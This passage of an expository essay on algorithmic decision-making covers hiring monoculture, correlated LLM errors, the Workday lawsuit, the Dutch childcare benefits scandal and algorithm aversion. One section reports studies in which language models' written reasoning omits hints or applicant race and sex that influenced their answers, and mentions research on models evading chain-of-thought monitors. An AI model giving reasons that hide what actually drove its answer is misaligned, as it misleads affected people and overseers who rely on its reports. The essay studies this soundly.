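Another worry is that monoculture excludes the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work. Polyculture can also keep excluding the same person, even when the rankings change. If one of two firms ranks three candidates ABC and the other ranks them CBA, they hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire A and C again, and B is still out of work. With a shared algorithm, the candidate rejected in the first year would be hired first after a reversal.

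### Loans and benefits

The argument works because a firm that turns down one candidate hires another. Where nobody has to fill a place, an extra rejection may not lead to an acceptance for someone else. Hedden and Raghavan's own example is film awards. Every awards show can give its prize to the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors with nothing.

They regard lending as more like hiring, because lenders have limited money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. As they say, that is true to a first approximation, but a lender can also lend less and put the money elsewhere. If lenders approve everyone above a fixed score, the table of rejections applies directly. Three lenders that each decline 20 percent of applicants would shut out 8 people in 1,000 if they judged independently, and 200 if they used one model. Whether real lending is closer to hiring or to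 the fixed-score case depends on how far lenders lower their standards when they have money left over.

The hiring model is an even worse fit for benefits that the law grants to everyone who qualifies. When an agency wrongly refuses a disabled claimant, the payment doesn't go to another claimant instead. If several programmes rely on the same faulty record, they can deny a family both food assistance and health cover, and no other family gains. The critics' original argument therefore still holds for entitlements like these.

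### A better algorithm and worse hires

Monoculture can also be bad for employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can hire worse people when both switch to an algorithm that is more accurate than their recruiters. Raghavan later joined Hedden in defending monoculture.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms, but the firms see only imperfect rankings. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a vendor's algorithm. The recruiters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

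A small example shows how this can go wrong. Two of three applicants are strong, and equally good, and the third is weak. Neither recruiters nor algorithm can tell the strong ones apart, so they order those two at random. They place the weak applicant as follows:

| Position of the weak applicant | Recruiter's ranking | Algorithm's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0% |
| Second | 40% | 55% |
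| Last | 40% | 45% |

The algorithm ranks applicants better. It never puts the weak applicant first, and it puts them last more often. But if both firms use it, they hire the top two people on the same list, so the weak applicant gets a job 55 percent of the time.

With separate recruiters, the first firm hires the weak applicant 20 percent of the time. The other 80 percent of the time, it hires a strong one, and the second firm chooses between the two people left. Its recruiter ranks the weak applicant first 20 percent of the time and second 40 percent of the time. In half of those second-place cases, the first firm has already hired the person ranked above the weak applicant. The second firm therefore prefers the weak applicant to the remaining strong one 20% + 20% = 40 percent of the time. The overall chance that one of the firms hires the weak applicant is 20% + 80% × 40% = 52 percent,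 slightly better than with the algorithm.

Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter, however. These are a firm's chances of hiring a strong applicant:

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 74% | 70% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 89% | 72.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up at 72.5 percent, when they could have had 74. The firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, including any mistake in it, whereas a separate recruiter would have assessed the candidates independently.

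Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better, on average, when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking, because more good candidates are then left. Under these conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that both firms will adopt even though this leaves them worse off in total.

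The theorem doesn't show that every shared algorithm has this effect. In the example, an algorithm that never ranked the weak applicant first, and ranked them second less than 52 percent of the time, would improve hiring overall. Hedden and Raghavan call the losses in the original model modest. They also cite later work by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by choosing freely.

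### Pooled information and exploration

Hedden and Raghavan nonetheless grant that polyculture has an advantage here, because several firms that assess a candidate separately have more information between them than one algorithm. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates had true values with a standard deviation of 1, and each assessment added an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms with their own algorithms hired better candidates than firms sharing a single algorithm that was no more accurate.

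Hedden and Raghavan find a related objection even more persuasive. A platform that always shows recruiters the candidates with the best records may never correct its mistakes about the others. If the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a good profile, the platform ranks it lower, fewer people see it, and the mistake persists. With several separate platforms, a candidate who was unlucky on one may do well on another. They prove a version of this for a choice between two options whose quality nobody knows at first. In their model, everyone picks the option with the better record so far, and over a long enough period a monoculture is more likely to misidentify the better one.

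Even firms that share a model have to do some exploration when hiring, because they can't all employ the same favourite and most must try someone further down the list. Polyculture, in which firms use different models, still did better in a simulation of repeated hiring with 100 candidates and 200 rounds.

One proposed answer to both problems is to combine the algorithms into a single system that averages every firm's estimate and gives all firms the result. If 25 firms' errors are independent, averaging cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.1. In the first simulation, the combined system led to slightly better hires than polyculture, and in the repeated simulation its total performance was significantly better.

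They doubt that anyone would build it. One firm may use a personality test and another may look at social media, but a central developer might not think it worth paying to collect both. To include hiring managers' judgement, the developer would have to ask each of them about each candidate, which could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. They are more hopeful about competition, since a firm can profit by finding good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. Large platforms also already experiment with lower-ranked results.

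Averaging removes only the errors that differ between algorithms. If they all undervalue the same applicants, the combined system will too, and it will do so for every employer. The benefit of either polyculture or a combined system therefore depends on how much the models' mistakes differ.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Large language models make this question more pressing because they can read a résumé and a job advert as ordinary text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, the average was about 60 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. On another,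 where most questions had ten options, it was 42 percent, compared with an expected 13.

Some of this agreement may reflect tempting wrong answers more than shared flaws, because the measure counts all wrong answers alike. But wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company or with the same basic architecture. They also matched more often between more accurate models, even from different companies, so employers may get less variety than they hope for by choosing different good models.

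Kim and colleagues then had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés. They simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, the figure was around 20 percent. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates.

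In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for jobs at 30 firms with one opening each, so half had to miss out under any system. A single shared model now had some advantages. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because firms tended to want the same people, who could then choose between offers. With a shared model, sending out 30 applications instead of one only doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. That helps people who don't have time to apply everywhere. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms hired the weakest people when all used one randomly chosen model, and the best when each used one of the five companies' latest models. The latest models' errors were more alike, but their accuracy outweighed this.

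Those models dated from around 2024. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten newer open models from different developers. They had each model choose between two job applicants in 76 occupations, and varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest race, sex and age. They tested each model both in its base version, which has only learned to predict text, and after post-training, the stage that teaches it to follow instructions and answer usefully.

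An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other person more than half the time. If the models had chosen at random, about 1 percent of applicants would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6 percent with the base versions and 17.3 percent after post-training.

Most of the increase came from models agreeing about skills, degrees and job titles, which employers would generally want. But post-training also made the models 3.6 percent less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. The post-trained models excluded 20.1 percent of older applicants and 14.5 percent of younger ones. There was no such consistent shift for race or sex, and the models tended to favour Black and female applicants.

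The experiment used lists of skills and past jobs instead of full résumés, and models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the exact rates may not carry over to the systems employers buy. It also can't show how many people would end up jobless, because one applicant in each pair was always chosen. Its more useful finding is that models from ten developers on three continents were prejudiced against much the same applicants, so an older applicant would gain little by looking for an employer that uses a different model.

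### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit raises the same issue about real employers. Workday sells software that companies use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017, and that every employer turned him down. He is suing Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

The age claim rests on disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the claim. She reasoned in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that they shared a central question: whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged older people. Differences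 in their qualifications, or in how much weight each employer gave the recommendations, didn't change that. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that Mobley had to meet only a low standard at this stage. The court has not found that the software discriminates.

One of the disputed tools compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday denies that it recommends or screens out anyone, and says its customers can switch the AI features off.

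In April 2026 the two sides in the Workday case were arguing over whether an appeals court should decide immediately if the age claim was legally viable (Mealey's, *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal*, 2026). In June Judge Lin ruled that Workday must also face nationwide claims under a California discrimination law (Miller, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, 2026). By September the plaintiffs were seeking a class action (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

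Workday's reply in November in effect denies that there is a monoculture. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, which oppose the class action and ask the judge to break up the age group, now more than 15,000 people. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on. Of the roughly 600 employers covered by the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled one of the features. Workday also says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

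If those figures are right, fewer than a fifth of these employers could have been using the disputed tools, and counting a vendor's customers greatly overstates how many share a model. Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the features. This is weak evidence, because people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit. A better test would compare success rates by age among all applicants at both kinds of employer, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include ages. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect when everyone uses one algorithm. In principle it should be, but after more than three years of litigation, neither side has shown whether Workday's software treats older applicants worse. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

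## What makes a decision opaque, and whether people are any clearer

A decision process is opaque when the people it affects, or the people who must check it, cannot learn its reasons. Even a simple rule is opaque if somebody conceals it. The averaging rule behind Robodebt can be stated in one sentence, but the officials who proposed the scheme to Cabinet left it out. Other rules are hard to understand even after everyone has seen them. The second premise, that automation makes reasons harder to see, therefore covers several problems with different remedies. It also implies that human reasons are easier to see, which some psychologists and philosophers doubt.

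### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep its system secret, people may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or a model learned from data may be too complex for anyone to follow.

The FICO credit score can decide whether an American gets a loan, but its formula is a legally protected secret. The formula could be disclosed to the public, or to a regulator who examines it in confidence. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky doubts that disclosure achieves much by itself, according to a summary of his work published by IEET, a technology ethics institute. Many people already have a right to check the information behind their credit score but never use it. Publishing a formula can also help people game it, especially those who can pay for advice.

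A lack of technical knowledge was the obstacle when a Dutch member of parliament asked the government to publish a model that the tax authority had used to select benefit claims for checking. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021) replied that the model was an IT application and that nobody could turn it into readable documents at the press of a button. It sent more than 70 documents and offered a technical briefing. Most politicians couldn't have done much with the code without someone independent to explain it. Courts and parliaments that often face such systems will need staff who can read them.

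Complexity is harder to fix. If a checklist has 30 yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points, anyone can read the 30 numbers and see how many points a "yes" to question 12 adds. In a learned model, the effect of each answer may depend on all the others, and 30 questions have 2³⁰, or more than a billion, possible combinations of answers, too many for anyone to read through. Strandburg (2019) explains in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that developers use such models anyway because a more complicated model can always fit the training data more closely. Better education doesn't solve this problem, because the developers themselves may be unable to interpret the model. An agency can choose a simpler model, accept an approximate explanation, or test how the model behaves without fully understanding it.

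### Why one decision went the way it did

Suppose a bank's model turns down a self-employed plumber's loan application. She wants to know why, and a useful answer might be that two more years of accounts would have got her the loan. A regulator wants to know how the model treats self-employed people in general. The bank wants to know whether the people it turns down would have failed to repay.

Answering one of these questions may not help with the others. Once the plumber knows that her income looked too irregular, she can correct a wrong figure, but she can't tell from her own case whether the bank refuses women more often than men with the same figures. The bank can compare predictions with repayments and find that the model predicts well, without being able to explain a single score. Anyone who knew the Robodebt rule could have recalculated a debt exactly, but the debt would still have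 been wrong.

Good results on past cases can't fully replace an understanding of the rule. A model may do badly on cases unlike those it learned from, and as Strandburg points out, no calculation can show in advance how well it will handle them. People who can read a rule can at least try to imagine such cases. For example, someone reading the home care questionnaire could have asked how an amputee should answer the question about foot problems. The designers of an inscrutable model can examine its training data, inputs and target, but they can't follow its logic, so they may discover such a problem only after an amputee has applied.

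### Human reasons after the fact

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think critics hold software to a standard that people have never met. They support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions but question what kind of explanation it should be. Their main example is a 2018 report by a British House of Lords committee, which thought it unacceptable to use any AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Nobody holds loan officers to this standard, even though an applicant's clothes may sway them within seconds and they may later give a more respectable reason for refusing.

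The classic evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly all denied it.

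Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their choices often don't observe their own thinking. Instead, they offer a plausible theory of why someone would make that choice, and they are right when the theory happens to match the actual reason. The shoppers in the stocking experiment were sincere, so asking them to be more honest wouldn't have helped. But the experiment doesn't show how often officials get their reasons wrong, because the stockings were identical and the shoppers had no good reason for their choice. An official who refuses a claim because a form arrived late usually has a good reason and can report it.

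Zerilli and colleagues argue that even a true account of someone's brain would rarely be the explanation people want. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday night because she is saving for a house, saying so is a good explanation, and much better than a catalogue of her brain states. People usually want to know why one thing happened and not another, and want to hear only the factors that mattered most. An applicant should get the same kind of explanation from a machine. Zerilli and colleagues fear that demands to inspect the inner workings would keep accurate systems from being used where they could do the most good.

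That argument is convincing for the plumber, who has no use for a list of a million model weights. It is less convincing for the people who have to find out why a system keeps making the same mistake, because they need to know how it works internally.

### Overrating human experts

People also seem to overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues in which online participants read about a decision by either a human expert or an algorithm. The decisions were how likely a defendant was to reoffend, whether a scan showed disease, and whom to hire after a video interview. In all three cases, people who read about the human expert said they understood the process better.

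Other participants first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would reach the decision. Explaining tends to make people notice gaps in what they know. It lowered their ratings for both, but more for the human, and in some cases the difference between the two disappeared.

The researchers suspected that people imagine an expert thinks as they would. Two further experiments support this. When participants heard that judging a defendant's risk was easy for non-experts, they felt they understood the human expert better, but their ratings for the algorithm didn't change. Thinking about how they differed from a radiologist made participants less confident that they understood the radiologist, but thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect.

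These ratings come from people with nothing at stake and concern only a bare description of an expert at work. A real defendant would also have a hearing, a lawyer and usually a written judgment. The experiments give a reason to discount the common feeling that human decisions are clear and machine decisions are mysterious, but they don't show that people understand algorithms better than they think they do.

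### Testing for discrimination

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that discrimination is easier to find in an algorithm than in a person, even if nobody can follow the algorithm's inner workings. A recruiter who rejects a woman can always say that the other candidate seemed more impressive. The recruiter may believe this, and a court has little to check it against.

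Investigators can examine which outcome an algorithm's developers chose to predict, which facts they let it use and which past cases they trained it on. They can also experiment on the algorithm. Suppose an auditor takes 10,000 old loan applications, changes only the applicant's sex and runs them again. If changing male applicants to female turns 300 approvals into refusals and only 40 refusals into approvals, being a woman lowers an applicant's chance of approval. Nobody could run this test on a loan officer, who would remember the files and notice the change.

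A model that passes this test may still discriminate. It might not use an applicant's sex but still count gaps in employment against her, and such gaps are more common among women. The auditor therefore has to compare results for men and women and check whether employment gaps predict failure to repay. This too is easier when the model and its data are available. Kleinberg and his co-authors stress that the benefits depend on somebody keeping the records and letting investigators use them. A company that can keep its model secret may have good reasons to refuse.

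### What institutions want reasons for

Like Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, Strandburg rejects the reply that people are black boxes too. She argues that institutions that ask officials for reasons never expected an accurate report of what went on in the officials' heads.

If an official tells an applicant that her claim was refused because she hadn't paid her share of the costs, she can win by producing a receipt, whether or not the missing payment was the official's real motive. A stated reason can therefore be useful without being the true cause of the decision. But if the official was really moved by the applicant's surname and gives a reason that is correct and legally sufficient, checking that reason won't expose the prejudice, though comparing many decisions might. So Strandburg is right that stated reasons help to catch mistakes in a single case, and Kleinberg's group is right that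 tests on many cases help to catch prejudice.

Strandburg also points out that people inside an institution need reasons from each other. In a large agency, some people set the aims, others write the criteria, and others apply them to cases. Suppose an official receives a risk score of 0.8 for a claimant who has recently been ill. If she doesn't know whether the model took the illness into account, she can't adjust the score sensibly, and might count the illness twice or leave it out.

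Officials can apply some rules without knowing the reasons for them, such as the legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood. But a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence has to know what the recommendation was based on. An unexplained score therefore does the most damage where the law expects an official to use judgement.

### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is an example of these problems. Parents receive the benefit in advance, and the tax authority later works out what they were entitled to. It falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many had to repay money they couldn't afford. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

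From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority used a "risk classification model" to choose which claims for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check by hand. Employees had built it from examples of correct and incorrect claims. Each month, before the payments went out, the model gave every new or changed claim a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. Between 2014 and 2019 they reviewed about 79,000 people this way, according to the Ministerie van Financiën (2022).

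The model used factors such as income, the number of children, whether the parent was single, and the distance between home and the childcare provider. It also used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being one raised the score, though never enough by itself to get a claim selected. Staff had included citizenship partly because of a recent benefit fraud involving people brought from Bulgaria, and partly because they had found more mistakes in claims from non-citizens. Its influence shrank as the model received more examples of correct claims from non-citizens, and the tax authority removed it from the childcare model in October 2018.

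The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020) that this use of nationality was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for privacy violations in the scandal, according to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens.

Some information about citizenship remained after the question about it was removed. In 2022 the ministry acknowledged that another input, the age of a person's citizen service number, was linked to nationality. According to the tax authority's documents, the purpose of this input was to find out how long someone had been in the Netherlands.

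### What staff and parents knew

The officials who reviewed the selected claims knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. One argument for withholding the score is that a reviewer who sees 0.9 may start looking for guilt instead of judging the file for herself. But a model had marked every file the officials received as risky, and they couldn't tell whether the suspicion rested on the hours of childcare or on the parent's nationality, so they couldn't have told a parent who asked.

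Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes parents who had to send more evidence but often couldn't find out which information the tax authority considered wrong or missing. Amnesty calls the model a black box and blames it for part of this secrecy. But a reviewer who had found a missing signature could have told the parent without explaining how the model worked.

The tax authority also gave wrong information to those supposed to supervise it. In July 2017 it told the regulator that it didn't use nationality to select childcare claims for extra checks and held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that these statements were incorrect or incomplete. In December 2021 the finance ministry told parliament that the office's investigations of suspected organised fraud had not used the model. Four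 months later it corrected this, writing that a team involved in starting such investigations had been adding the risk scores to its assessments.

In Burrell's terms, secrecy explains more of this than complexity does. The ministry could describe the model's inputs and how the influence of citizenship had fallen over time, but it admitted that it had lacked a proper review of the model's results as a whole. The tax authority had evaluated the technical performance, the handling of cases and the money recovered, but it didn't look properly at who was being selected until the end of 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented. The ministry thought this was partly because people on low incomes receive the highest benefits, but it couldn't rule out bias.

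That analysis supports Kleinberg and his co-authors in one respect, because investigators could compare the people selected with everyone who received benefits, even years later, and find a pattern that no single file would have revealed. It also shows that being able to test a system does little good if nobody tests it. The deputy ombudsman had already questioned the citizenship indicator in 2013 and, after hearing the benefits office's explanation, said that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect.

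### The model, the law and the officials

Officials used the model to choose whom to check, but the amount a parent had to repay after a mistake depended on a strict reading of the law. For example, if a parent on a low income has childcare costs of €10,400 a year, the state pays up to 96 percent, or €9,984, and she pays the remaining €416. If she paid only €300, officials could demand the whole €9,984 back because €116 was missing. If an official also labelled her a fraudster, any debt above €3,000 was attributed to intent or gross negligence without further checks, and she lost the right to repay in instalments.

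The tax authority also had a financial reason to be harsh, because it had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself. Officials discriminated without the model, too. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they chose to search a database for every applicant with that nationality, and investigated all 6,047. Some officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

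Selection itself could do harm. Amnesty writes that it led directly to suspended payments. The ministry says, however, that new applicants could wait up to several months for their first payment, while people already receiving the benefit kept the old amount and waited only for an increase. Even on the ministry's account, a parent who can't pay the nursery during the wait may lose the place or her job.

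Nobody has calculated how much of the total harm the model caused. Amnesty calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims, but this figure can't be compared directly with the 79,000 people reviewed, because the 79,000 includes people reviewed over rent benefits and many of the reviews may have done no lasting damage. In 2022 the ministry planned to compare the two groups.

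If the office had picked claims at random and kept everything else the same, parents would still have lost thousands of euros over small errors, though fewer of them would have been poor, single or foreign. If it had kept the model but asked parents to repay only what they had been overpaid, the checks would have been discriminatory and often slow, but far fewer families would have been ruined. So the law and the officials probably caused most of the financial damage, and the model helped determine who suffered it.

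### Reasons written by language models

The Dutch reviewers received files without reasons, but a large language model could attach a page of plain-language reasons to every file within seconds. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what drives the answer, and in 2025 several groups tested whether it does.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. In the remaining cases, the written reasoning presented some other route to the answer. The result resembles the one with the stockings, except that the researchers could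 repeat each question with a single change and see what made the difference.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found the same problem in hiring. When they had models screen job applicants and added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between otherwise similar applicants of different race or sex, in favour of Black and female applicants. A rejected applicant who read the models' written reasoning would have found ordinary remarks about skills and experience, and no sign that race or sex had played a part.

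A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), found that on such tasks the text has to contain much of the work. But many decisions about people don't require written reasoning. For example, a model can form a preference between two short CVs without writing anything down.

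All these results come from models available in 2025, and the rates may be quite different for other models. An agency would have to test the model it uses. For example, it could change a claimant's nationality and check whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasons mention nationality. The reasons could be useful even if they fail that test. If the model writes that a parent's contract has no signature, an official or the parent can check the contract.

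## Whether people trust machines more than people

The third premise is that people trust an automated decision more readily than a human one. This matters most for the officials who check a system's output, because any mistake they accept affects the claimant. Asking officials whether they trust the system won't settle the question, because trust is an attitude and can differ a good deal from reliance, which is what people do with the output.

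People don't accurately report how much they rely on guidance. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half computer-generated, and asked which were which. Each face came with guidance, and half of the guidance was wrong. Anyone who ignored it would have agreed with it on about 40 faces, however good they were at the task. People who said they had read the guidance but not used it agreed with it on 43.5 faces on average, so it had apparently swayed them a little. Those who said they had always used it agreed with it on only about 50.

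When the advice is a number, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose an official plans to give a disabled man 20 hours of care a week, but settles on 24 after a program recommends 30. She has moved 4 of the 10 hours towards the program's advice, so she gives it a weight of 0.4. She shows algorithm aversion if the same recommendation from a colleague would have moved her to 27, and algorithm appreciation if it would have moved her only to 22.

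We can infer little from a weight of 0.4 alone, since she may discount everybody's advice just as much. To detect aversion or appreciation, an experiment has to compare how much weight people give the same advice from a machine and from a person. It also matters whether people had seen the source make mistakes and whether the advice was right, because following good advice is sensible.

### Aversion and appreciation

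The term algorithm aversion comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. They found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes discounted its advice, even when it did better than humans. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, the paper showed that people forgive a machine's errors less easily than a person's.

Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave identical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

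Both results can be right, because Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail and Logg's had not. People may start with high expectations of a machine and then give up on it too quickly. In an agency, a system's reputation would then suffer badly from the errors people noticed, but not from the ones they missed. An official who refuses a valid claim on a program's advice may never hear of the mistake unless the claimant appeals.

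Trust also depends on the people and the setting. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the field. Learning that a machine is involved can also change what people do. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which a chatbot was as good at selling as a professional salesperson, but purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine.

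### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Researchers have since run hundreds of experiments that compare responses to machines and to people. Meta-analyses combine their results using a common measure, usually Cohen's d. In these comparisons, d is the average response to the AI minus the average response to the human, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A positive value means that people responded more favourably to the AI.

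*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from 136 studies and found an average d of −0.15, a slight preference for people. If responses follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen person judging the AI would respond more favourably than a randomly chosen person judging the human about 46 percent of the time. The results varied widely, with a quarter above 0.26 and another quarter below −0.42.

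*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) found a similar average of −0.21 across 440 results on consumers. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. Some of the aversion that earlier researchers measured may therefore have come from unfamiliarity with AI or from artificial experiments.

A third meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), tried to explain why the results vary so much. It covered 442 results from 163 studies. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each study's setting on whether people would see the AI as more capable than humans and whether the task needed a personal approach. Where the AI seemed more capable and no personal approach was needed, people preferred it, with a d of 0.27. In all other settings they preferred humans, with a d of −0.50.

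Both conditions have to hold. A man applying for home care might accept that a program calculates hours better than an official does and still want someone to notice what is unusual about his case. The explanation has a weakness, because the ratings came from coders rather than the experiments' participants.

Li and colleagues tested more of these influences at once. The table gives the estimated change in d for some of them, with the others held constant.

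| Feature of the study | Change in d |
|---|---|
| People see the AI as more capable than humans | +0.48 |
| Participants earn a reward for doing well | +0.36 |
| The AI is general-purpose, not specialised | +0.28 |
| The task involves moral judgement | −0.20 |
| The task involves sensitive personal data | −0.23 |
| The researchers measured behaviour, not attitudes | −0.27 |
| The AI acts by itself instead of advising | −0.34 |
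| The AI looks or talks like a human | −0.38 |

By these estimates, people would respond much less favourably to a program that decided disability claims by itself than to one that advised on a morally neutral task with no private data, because moral judgement, sensitive data and acting alone together lower d by about 0.77. These figures come from comparing different studies, so some of the differences could have other causes. The meta-analyses also have conflicting results on some features. *Not all AI is created equal* found the most negative responses to robots, while *AI aversion or appreciation?* found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body.

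A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people rated advice from AI and humans about equally when they only had to judge it, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. This preference was weaker when the decision felt remote from their own lives, as it may for an official deciding somebody else's claim.

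"Behaviour" in this research often means choosing to use an AI or trying it out. Most officials don't get to choose, because their agency has already bought the system. They see its answer on the screen and decide whether to change it. An official who would never have chosen to consult an algorithm might still leave its answer unchanged once it is on the form.

### A wrong mark under two labels

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this kind of correction. They asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that already had an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an algorithm had.

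Each exercise had five parts, and a list beside it showed which were correct. In the harsh version, four of the five were right, so the work merited 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so it merited 2. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to one of the four combinations of label and error. After entering a new mark, teachers rated the person or machine that had given the old one.

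The researchers measured how far the teacher's new mark was from the fair one. This remaining error would be 3 points if the teacher left the 5 unchanged and zero if the teacher corrected it fully.

| Error in the original mark | Average remaining error, colleague's mark | Average remaining error, algorithm's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 where the work merited 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient: 5 where the work merited 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

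Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought it came from an algorithm. The paper puts the increase at 22 percent, based on an estimate of 0.30 points that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics. The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. Even the adjusted effect is modest on a ten-point scale, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points.

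With lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was much less precise. Its confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so teachers may still have treated the two sources differently, and the effect could be as large as the one for harsh marks. However, when the researchers analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

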